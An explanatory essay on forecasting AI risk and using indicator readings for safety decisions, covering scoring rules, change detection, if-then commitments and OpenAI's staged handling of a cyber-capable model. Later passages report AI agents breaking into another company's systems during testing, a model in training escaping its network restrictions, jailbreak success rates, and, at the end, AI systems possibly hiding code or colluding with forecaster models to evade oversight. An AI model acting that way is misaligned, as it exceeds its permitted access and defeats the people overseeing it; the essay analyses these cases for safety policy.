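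But this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether people update as they said they would, because different panels answered different questions. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but that can't explain the lower figure, since a broader definition should raise the probability. The mix of people could explain it, because opinions varied so much. A quarter of the second group put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more, so a somewhat different selection could have moved the median a long way. Some may not have known about o3's result, and others may have had good reasons to think it mattered less than the first panel had assumed.

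The follow-up to the trial avoids one of these problems because the same people answered twice. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the results and estimated the outbreak risk again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Their answers about a future trial suggest how much the real trial's result might have changed their forecasts. Their median risk was 0.7% if the future trial found a 25% success rate and 0.3% if it found 5%, a fall of more than half. These forecasters had expected a success rate of about 27% in the real trial and learned that it was 5.2%, but their median risk fell by only a third. They may have updated too little. However, a trial of 2026 models would be more informative about 2028 than a trial of 2025 models, so it should change forecasts more. The medians are also rounded,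 so the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to more than half.

For a clean test, researchers would ask each person what they will believe after each possible result, then ask again once the result is known. Active Site wanted forecasters to state in advance how the trial would change their views, so the data for this test may exist. Parry and colleagues give group medians, which can't show whether each person's later beliefs matched their predictions.

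The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of both *Conditional Trees* and the 2025 biorisk study, had run tests of this kind on political experts, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Before an event, he asked experts how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then fixes how confident they should be afterwards. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view and gives the event a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to

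0.8 × 20% / (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%) = 57%

Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required. Those who explained everything with one big idea changed least. Many argued that their prediction had almost come true, that it would still come true, or that the conditions they had assumed were never met. Some misremembered their forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been.

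These experts were defending theories on which they had built their reputations, and a superforecaster estimating the risk of an outbreak has less to defend. The excuses can also be correct. If o3 passed the test but proved little help in a laboratory, the expert in the example above could rightly say, "The conditions I assumed were never met."

When a panel hasn't changed its forecast, a decision-maker therefore has to choose between the panel's earlier conditional forecast and its latest forecast. The conditional forecast is the better guide if the panel is just stubborn, and the latest forecast is better if the panel has learned something else in the meantime. Collecting the panel's written reasons with both forecasts would help to show which is true. In the virology case, an expert could have written beforehand that she was assuming practical help in the laboratory when she gave 1.5%.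 McCaslin and colleagues propose to check their own forecasters when the first questions from the conditional trees resolve in 2030.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts in repeated waves. In the ninth, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about catastrophes caused by AI that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

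| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the risk by 2050 and 2100 is five times as high.

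These ratios don't measure the effect of faster progress on the risk. The experts estimated the risk they would expect if they learned that progress had been rapid, and learning that would also change what they expected about other things. For instance, they gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Governments that intervene might slow progress and also make AI safer in other ways. Slow progress would then be more likely to occur alongside good regulation, and part of the lower risk would come from the regulation. Slowing AI down by some other means, such as a shortage of chips, wouldn't bring that part of the benefit.

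The panel's forecasts of cybercrime show the same problem. The experts expected Americans to report losses of $25 billion to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Progress after 2026 can't add to that year's losses, so at least part of the $6 billion gap must be inference. Rapid progress through 2030 would suggest that AI was already more useful to criminals in 2026.

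Some of the difference in catastrophe risk is probably causal. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the survey can't separate this effect from the rest of the difference.

The scenarios are also assumptions. Nobody can observe today which one the world is in, so using the table requires a probability P(x) for each, which would be unnecessary if x were a measured driver. For an earlier LEAP report, researchers asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. As titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the report wrongly stated the result as the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

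The probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid". Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. The institute corrected the wording of its report. It had asked about the panel's choice because it could score those answers later, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really rapid.

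The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' figures at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without mentioning a scenario. If these are unconditional forecasts, both pass the coherence check, since they lie between the slow and rapid figures. If there were only two scenarios, they would imply a probability of about 24% or 25% for rapid progress. But LEAP has also used a moderate scenario. If the risk by 2030 in that scenario were 0.3%, any probability of rapid progress from zero to 24% would be consistent with the 2030 forecast.

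A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that people can forecast such catastrophes. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these numbers, unlike most forecasts that policymakers see, don't come from a validated model or method. One of its two authors advises LEAP and values its work, so he doesn't object to surveying experts in general. The objection is strongest for the forecasts to 2100, which nobody can score in time to help the people using them. The ratio between the risks in two scenarios may be more reliable than the figures themselves, because an expert who exaggerates both risks by the same factor still gets the ratio right. But that doesn't help if the expert is wrong about how risk depends on progress.

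The cybercrime forecasts are easier to test. For 2031, the experts expected reported losses of $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI will publish the actual figures, but someone will still have to judge which scenario occurred. The panel could avoid this by conditioning on a measured indicator instead, such as the best ECI score at the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) puts conditional questions to AI models too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the models that the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones.

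## Testing conditional forecasts and detecting a changed link

Before relying on a conditional forecast, a government would want to know how well similar forecasts have done. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

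Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because other scoring systems tempted forecasters to state something they didn't believe. A forecaster who believes rain has a 40% chance expects a squared-error penalty of 0.24 if she says 40%, but 0.40 if she says 0%.

*Skill* compares a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate:

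skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of the base rate)

Take the link from the first section again, 40% when the driver is high and 10% when it is low, and suppose the driver is high a third of the time. The base rate is then 20%. Five forecasts might turn out like this:

| Driver | Forecast | Event | Squared error | Squared error of the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.64 |
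| High | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Low | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Low | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Low | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The skill is 1 − 0.11/0.16, or 31%. But if the one event had followed a low reading, the skill would have been −44%, so five forecasts are far too few to judge by. Over many forecasts, a forecaster who knew the link exactly would have a skill of only 12.5%, because knowing the driver still leaves most of the uncertainty about the outcome.

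### Calibration in each state of the driver

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters had given at least an 80% chance of rain.

Someone testing a conditional forecast should also check calibration separately for each state of the driver. In the example above, a forecaster who ignored the driver and always said 20% would be perfectly calibrated overall. Splitting her record by state would show that the event followed 40% of high readings and 10% of low ones.

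The split matters most when the high state is rare, because a large error in the link then barely changes the overall average, as with the 13% and 10.5% in the first section.

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that pooling different situations can also make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another. A forecaster who only repeats each town's usual figure has no skill in either, but appears to have 19% skill when measured against the combined base rate of 30%. Scoring forecasts of online fraud and of rare attacks together could have the same effect. Scoring each group separately avoids this, but each group needs enough cases.

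### Conditions that never occur

A forecaster who gives one probability for an outcome if a condition holds and another if it doesn't will be scored on only one of them. The biosecurity panel in the previous section made forecasts for 13 hypothetical advances in AI, and the forecasts for advances that don't happen in time will never be scored. Most of the forecasts that do get scored have conditions that were likely from the start, so forecasts about surprising advances, which a government would most need in an emergency, are the least tested.

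*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using the strategy game Freeciv. AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later turns. The researchers can copy the saved game, change one civilization's government or add 500 gold to its treasury, and let the modified game continue, so they can score forecasts for both the original and the changed world. Because they make the change themselves, this tests answers to the intervention question, P(Y | do(x)).

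Models' scores in the game only moderately predict their scores on real-world questions. Across 30 AI models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.43. For the nine models the researchers examined closely, the average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns ahead. The latter is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always forecasting 50%.

### Data as first published

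A backtest can make a method look more accurate than it would have been if it uses information that nobody had at the time. Government statisticians revise economic figures for months or years, so the 1980 figures in today's databases differ from those a forecaster had in 1980.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the main US index of leading indicators using only data available when each forecast would have been made. Earlier tests had used the revised index, whose compilers had also changed its components in response to past recessions. In real time, the index did little to improve forecasts of industrial production, though some later tests were more favourable. Robertson and Tallman reached quite different conclusions about which of several models forecast industrial production best when they used first-published data.

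Backtests that use AI measurements also need the figures that were available when the forecast was made. Someone backtesting a forecast from August 2025 should use METR's original time horizon for GPT-5, 138 minutes, since the revised figure of 214 minutes didn't exist until January 2026. Evaluators therefore need to keep every old version of their results, with dates.

### Why rare harms are hard to score

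Treat the biosecurity panel's 0.3% and 1.5% as rival estimates of the risk of a major epidemic in every year from now on. After n years without an epidemic, the evidence favours the lower estimate by

(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ to 1

Ten years without an epidemic favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only 1.13 to 1. Reaching ten to one would take n = ln 10 / ln(0.997/0.985), or about 190 such years. A single epidemic would favour 1.5% by five to one, because it is five times as likely at that risk, and cancelling this out would take about 133 years without an epidemic. Even if the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in 190 years would be 43%.

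The Brier score can't get around this. In a quiet year, the two forecasts score 0.000009 and 0.000225, both almost perfect.

### Testing the method on frequent outcomes

Forecasters can test a method for predicting rare outcomes on related outcomes that happen often. For the week after a magnitude 7 earthquake, the California aftershock formula predicts an average of 0.9 shocks of magnitude 6 or more, but about 60 of magnitude 4 or more. By counting the smaller shocks, seismologists can find out within days whether the formula predicts too many or too few.

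For AI, the frequent outcomes might be successful scams, completed attacks on test networks or novices' results in a laboratory. If one forecaster gives such an outcome a 40% probability and another gives it 15%, about 15 independent cases will on average favour the correct figure by ten to one.

The results can discredit an estimate of a rare harm more easily than they can confirm it. In the trial described earlier, forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did, so any estimate of epidemic risk that relied on the 27% needs revising. If 27% had succeeded, the trial would have supported only that part of the estimate. The estimated chance of completing the remaining stages, and therefore the final risk, could still have been wrong by a factor of ten.

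Seismologists can use the number of small shocks to estimate the number of large ones because thousands of past sequences show how the two are related. No similar relation connects a panel's accuracy on fraud to its accuracy on epidemics. A panel with a good record on fraud deserves more trust than one with a bad record, but its members may have learned from frequent feedback that they would never get about epidemics.

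Simulations can produce many rare events quickly, and they sometimes reveal serious overconfidence. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of an AI model's forecasts of civilizations' treasuries in the game Freeciv. At the longest horizons, about half the results were lower than the model's 10th-percentile forecast, when only about 10% should have been. However, Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't adapt as human attackers would, so good calibration in the game wouldn't establish good calibration about real attacks.

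### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, reviewed the forecasts of AI progress to the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey organized by AI Digest. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
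| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

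The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, but revenue was almost twice what they expected. (The OSWorld result shows how revisions affect a score. Epoch first published it as 66.3%, and the correction doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.)

The error about revenue could come from the driver, if AI improved faster than expected, or from the link, if a given level of capability earned more than expected. A forecaster's total error is

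Y − f(x̂) = [Y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f(x̂)]

Y is the actual outcome, x the measured state of the driver, x̂ the state she had predicted, and f her link. Y − f(x) is the error of the link, including chance, and f(x) − f(x̂) is the error from mispredicting the driver. Suppose she predicted a benchmark score of 40, and her link gives revenue of $16 billion at a score of 40 and $20 billion at 50. If the score turns out to be 50 and revenue $30 billion, $4 billion of her $14 billion error comes from mispredicting the score and $10 billion from the link, including chance.

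We can't do this calculation for the survey because it didn't ask people what revenue they would expect at each level of capability. We can directly measure their errors about the driver, which were mostly small. The link is therefore the likelier source of the revenue error, but Cybench scores also rose much faster than expected, so this conclusion depends on which benchmark we use as the driver. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 have the same ambiguity.

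Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, at the top of the growth rates many forecasters mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores give some evidence that measuring the driver helps. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before that announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so forecasters overreacted a little but became more accurate.

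The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category.

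Epoch AI thinks people underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with biological weapons. If so, they misjudged the link between general capability and uplift. But OpenAI's risk level is the company's own judgement, and the laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit to novices. The forecasters may have been more wrong about OpenAI's classification than about uplift.

### Why a link changes

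A link that was right for past cases can become wrong when people respond to the forecasts. Suppose a warning of a 40% chance of attack leads companies to strengthen their defences, which halves the risk. Over many warnings, attacks will follow only 20% of the time. A forecaster who then lowers her estimate to 20% may persuade companies to relax, and the risk will return to 40%. To avoid this, she has to record whether companies strengthened their defences and estimate the risk both with and without the stronger defences.

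The economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument, now called the *Lucas critique*, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economic models describe how people have behaved, but people's behaviour depends partly on the policies they expect. A new policy can therefore change the relation that economists used to predict its effects.

His best-known example is the relation between inflation and output. Suppose output rises by half a percentage point for every point of inflation above what people expect. If they expect 2% and get 4%, output rises by 1%. In past data, raising inflation looks like a dependable way to raise output. But if the government makes 4% inflation permanent, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears.

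Lucas thought his argument mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts but was fundamental for judging policies. A forecaster can usually keep using a relation while policy stays the same. A government predicting the effects of a new rule for AI companies can't assume that the companies will behave as they did before the rule.

In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described a relation that failed after officials had relied on it. Around 1970, he and a colleague had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue for replacing direct limits on lending with control through interest rates. Once the limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by offering better rates, and the broad money supply grew far faster than the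 relation predicted.

Several other countries had similar trouble. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the relation usually broke down most clearly for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. Takeda and Ueda quote *Goodhart's law* as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to a University of Cambridge page, the broader version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's critics blamed lax monetary policy for the British failure, so that failure isn't clear evidence for his law.

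AI benchmarks are under this kind of pressure. According to Epoch AI, many developers optimize their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, and some people work full-time on raising the score. A given score may therefore indicate less general ability than it used to. Companies could also have reason to hide dangerous abilities, and many of the survey's forecasters thought they would avoid publishing high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny. In 2025, however, the published scores rose faster than the forecasters expected.

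Links can change without such pressure. If banks install better fraud detection, a model that would have enabled many thefts in 2026 may enable few in 2028. A link can also fail when AI becomes more capable than any system in the past data.

### Noticing that a link has changed

One bad forecast is usually due to chance, but a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the link has changed. A standard way to detect such a change is the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment.

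The forecaster first calculates each error using the measured state of the driver, so that a wrong prediction of the driver can't cause an alarm. She divides it by the errors' usual standard deviation to get z, and then updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Subtracting the allowance k from each error keeps small errors from accumulating, and the total never falls below zero. If k is 0.5 and the first three errors are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.8, the total goes from 0.7 to 0.5 to 1.8. A separate total tracks errors in the other direction. When either total exceeds a limit h, the forecaster investigates. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k at half the shift the forecaster wants to detect.

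With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a false alarm occurs once in 465 observations on average, according to the statistical software company JMP. If the average error shifts by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about 10 observations, and if it shifts by half a standard deviation, after about 38. Lowering h to 4 would bring the alarm for a one-standard-deviation shift after about 8 observations, but false alarms would occur once in 168 observations on average.

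With monthly data and the higher limit, a false alarm would occur about every 39 years, and the larger shift would take ten months to detect. The smaller shift would take more than three years, which is a long time for AI. Weekly data would reduce these delays to about ten weeks for the larger shift and nine months for the smaller one. But someone who watched 20 independent weekly series would get a false alarm about every 23 weeks.

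These rates assume that the errors are independent and roughly normal. Monthly recession forecasts from one long inversion of the yield curve don't have independent errors, so false alarms would be much more common. For rare events, the errors are far from normal. If the forecast is 0.3% a year, a single event gives an error of about 18 standard deviations and sets off the alarm. A quiet year gives an error of only −0.05 standard deviations, which the allowance removes, so the chart could never detect that the risk had fallen. The forecaster has to monitor frequent outcomes such as fraud instead.

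After an alarm, she can correct the link by the average of the recent errors. Lucas observed that economic forecasters already did this and that it improved their short-term forecasts. But with ten observations, her estimate of the shift has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations. The estimate will also tend to be too large, because the alarm goes off after unusually large errors. The correction doesn't show why the link changed, so she still has to find out whether attackers, defenders or the measurement is responsible.

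## Turning indicator readings into safety decisions

Even an accurate forecast leaves open whether the probability is high enough to act on. Meteorologists settle this with the *cost-loss rule*. Suppose acting costs C and avoids a loss of L, and the harm has probability p. Acting costs C for certain, while doing nothing costs p × L on average, so acting is cheaper when

p > C / L

If cancelling the Thursday trip costs the parents $200 and falling ill on it would cost them $600, cancelling saves them money on average when the probability of falling ill is above one third. That probability is 50% if a child is ill on Monday, so they cancel, and 2% if nobody is ill, so they go. They would also cancel at 40% or 70%, so they need a precise forecast only when the probability is close to one third.

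Safeguards usually remove only part of a risk, in which case L is the part of the loss they avoid. In the biosecurity panel's forecast for AI that helps non-experts in the laboratory, two safeguards cut the risk of a major epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction. If such an epidemic cost $1 trillion, L would be $680 billion, and the safeguards would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year (1.25% × $680 billion). At the panel's baseline risk of 0.3%, they would be worth only about $2 billion. A government that expected them to cost $5 billion should therefore pay for them only once tests show that AI gives non-experts as much help as the forecast assumes.

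### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* specifies a capability and the safeguard a developer must have in place once a model reaches it. The developer makes at least a rough cost-loss comparison in advance, so it doesn't have to argue about the threshold in the week of a profitable launch.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of 12 published safety policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

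OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. The company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches High before deploying it, and must also do so during development if the model reaches Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

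Developers can also add safeguards just because they can't rule a capability out. Anthropic did this for biological weapons risks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that August. The cost-loss rule supports this if the possible loss is much larger than the cost of the safeguards, because even a small probability of that loss then exceeds C/L.

These thresholds are described in words. No benchmark result is equivalent to "many well-defended critical systems", so someone has to judge whether the evidence fits the description. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards the company needs.

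### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had rated all its models up to then High or lower. This if-then rule therefore did not cover the break-in, which happened during internal testing. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems.

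The next warning came on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the following day. The company paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still waiting and the largest planned training run was on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered.

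OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

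According to the same announcement, Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automatic filters and monitors suspicious accounts, which should stop many of these people, but the announcement didn't include a success rate for all the protections together.

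The protections also cause false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they can stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Those interruptions are part of C, along with the monitoring and the delays. OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't include estimates of the probability of harm or the loss, so outsiders can't check the release against the cost-loss rule.

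Since September, OpenAI has released more models rated Critical. They include GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security testing that went to selected customers on 5 November. Its predecessor was rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI plans to offer GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in its programme for approved security testers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

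OpenAI has also become stricter about development. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the safety standards.

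### How far below the danger level to set a trigger

Pausing work gave OpenAI time to strengthen Astra's safeguards. A company that wants to keep developing its models while it builds safeguards has to start on the safeguards earlier, when the models are still well below the danger level.

Suppose safeguards take six months to build and the company tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger just after a test. The company finds out three months later and has safeguards six months after that, so capability can grow for nine months. The danger level must therefore be above the trigger by a factor of at least

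2^((test interval + time to build safeguards) / doubling time)

Published estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon range from 207 days to 89 days, depending mainly on the period. If the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours, the trigger has to be set as follows:

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Trigger for a 40-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2.5 times | 16 hours |
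| 4 months | 4.8 times | 8.4 hours |
| 89 days | 8.4 times | 4.7 hours |

A company that assumes the time horizon doubles every four months, when it actually doubles every 89 days, will set its trigger at 8.4 hours. In the worst case, its models will reach a 40-hour horizon 200 days later, about two and a half months before the safeguards are ready. If the test might also understate the horizon by half, the company has to halve the trigger.

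For an index that rises by a steady number of points, the margin is a fixed number of points to subtract from the dangerous score. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by 10.5 points in nine months. In the earlier invented example, models that score 156 solve a hacking task half the time, and a model that scores 10.5 points lower solves it 8% of the time. A company that considers a 50% success rate dangerous would therefore have to start work when the success rate reaches 8%.

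METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers' safety policies, includes early warning thresholds of this kind. If a model scores below them, the company is confident that it has not reached the danger level. The company repeats its full tests at least every six months, and whenever a model has used four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested. With six months between tests and a four-month doubling time, the margin rises from 4.8 to 8. The compute rule limits how much a model can improve between tests, however quickly the company works, but building safeguards still takes six months.

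The template also requires the company to halt development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate. If a company stopped improving its models as soon as a test showed that one had crossed the trigger, the margin would only need to cover the three months between tests. The factors would then be 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 instead of 2.5, 4.8 and 8.4. But one company's halt doesn't stop its competitors, so a government preparing for what any company might release still needs the larger margin.

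Even if the company measures the driver, it therefore still needs an upper bound on how fast its models could reach 40 hours, though it doesn't have to predict when they will. A bound is easier to defend than a forecast because overestimating the pace doesn't leave people unprotected. But a bound can still be too low, as AISI found when models substantially exceeded even its revised estimate of how fast their hacking ability was growing.

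### A trigger on the rate of progress

If AI systems take over AI research, the growth rate may jump and make any earlier bound too low. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a trigger on the growth rate. A company would cross it if AI caused progress to be at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

These numbers are meant to fit the companies' existing policies. OpenAI's threshold for AI research is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, if AI research automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Five times the normal pace for three months gives 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than usual. Twice the normal pace for a year also gives 12 extra months.

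To apply the trigger, evaluators would compare a company's latest model with its best model from at least three months earlier:

rate = (new score − old score) / (time between releases)

Anterola and colleagues tested this on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the ECI. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier, so scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast, which is well below the trigger. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

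Setting the threshold as high as five times the baseline pace helps prevent false alarms. If each score has a standard error of two points, a company whose pace had not changed would appear to have doubled it in about 7% of three-month comparisons, but would almost never appear to have increased it fivefold. The baseline must also come from a fixed period, because a moving baseline would rise as progress accelerated, and the comparison might never show a break.

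The drawback is that the warning comes late, because by the time a company crosses the trigger, its models have already gained at least 20 points in three months. If safeguards take six more months and the pace continues, the models will gain another 41 points in that time. Anterola and colleagues also point out that the measured progress came from research done before the new model was available to help, so the pace may already be higher.

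A company can avoid the trigger by delaying release. If it makes a 20.5-point improvement in three months but releases the model after six, the measured rate is only 2.5 times the trend. Evaluators would need the date the model was ready for internal use, which companies don't always publish.

The rate of progress doesn't show what caused the acceleration, so a company could attribute it to extra computing power instead of AI. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress leaves defenders less time whatever its cause, so it could justify more safeguards. This is a good reason to strengthen defences, but not to restrict automated research in particular, since restricting it wouldn't help if the cause was extra computing power.

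### Automated forecasters inside AI companies

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) argues that a dangerous capability may appear before any test detects it, so he proposes triggering regulation with forecasts instead of test results. A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company continued as planned.

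If the probability exceeded a set threshold, the company would have to pause development of its most advanced models while people audited the company. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. The cost-loss rule can use a probability directly, but a benchmark score must first be linked to a probability.

Each forecast must be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases GPT-7 by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that, within a year, the model substantially contributes to a biological incident that kills at least a million people.

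Abaluck analysed ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, and found that the best models are about as accurate as the median member of the public who takes part, but worse than superforecasters. Inside information might close the gap. He wants to test this on outcomes that occur often, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, before anyone relies on the forecasts. Good results would show that the forecasters can use a company's data, but would be much weaker evidence that they can predict million-death disasters, for the reasons given in the previous section. It would also be impossible to score a forecast that led to a pause, because the company would not have carried on as planned.

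Companies might hide information from the forecasters, and Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for this, including criminal liability. AI systems might also hide code or collude with a forecaster built on a similar model. Abaluck would use forecasters from several developers without telling the companies which ones, but he doesn't think anyone can prevent such evasion entirely. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run in isolated systems that released only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

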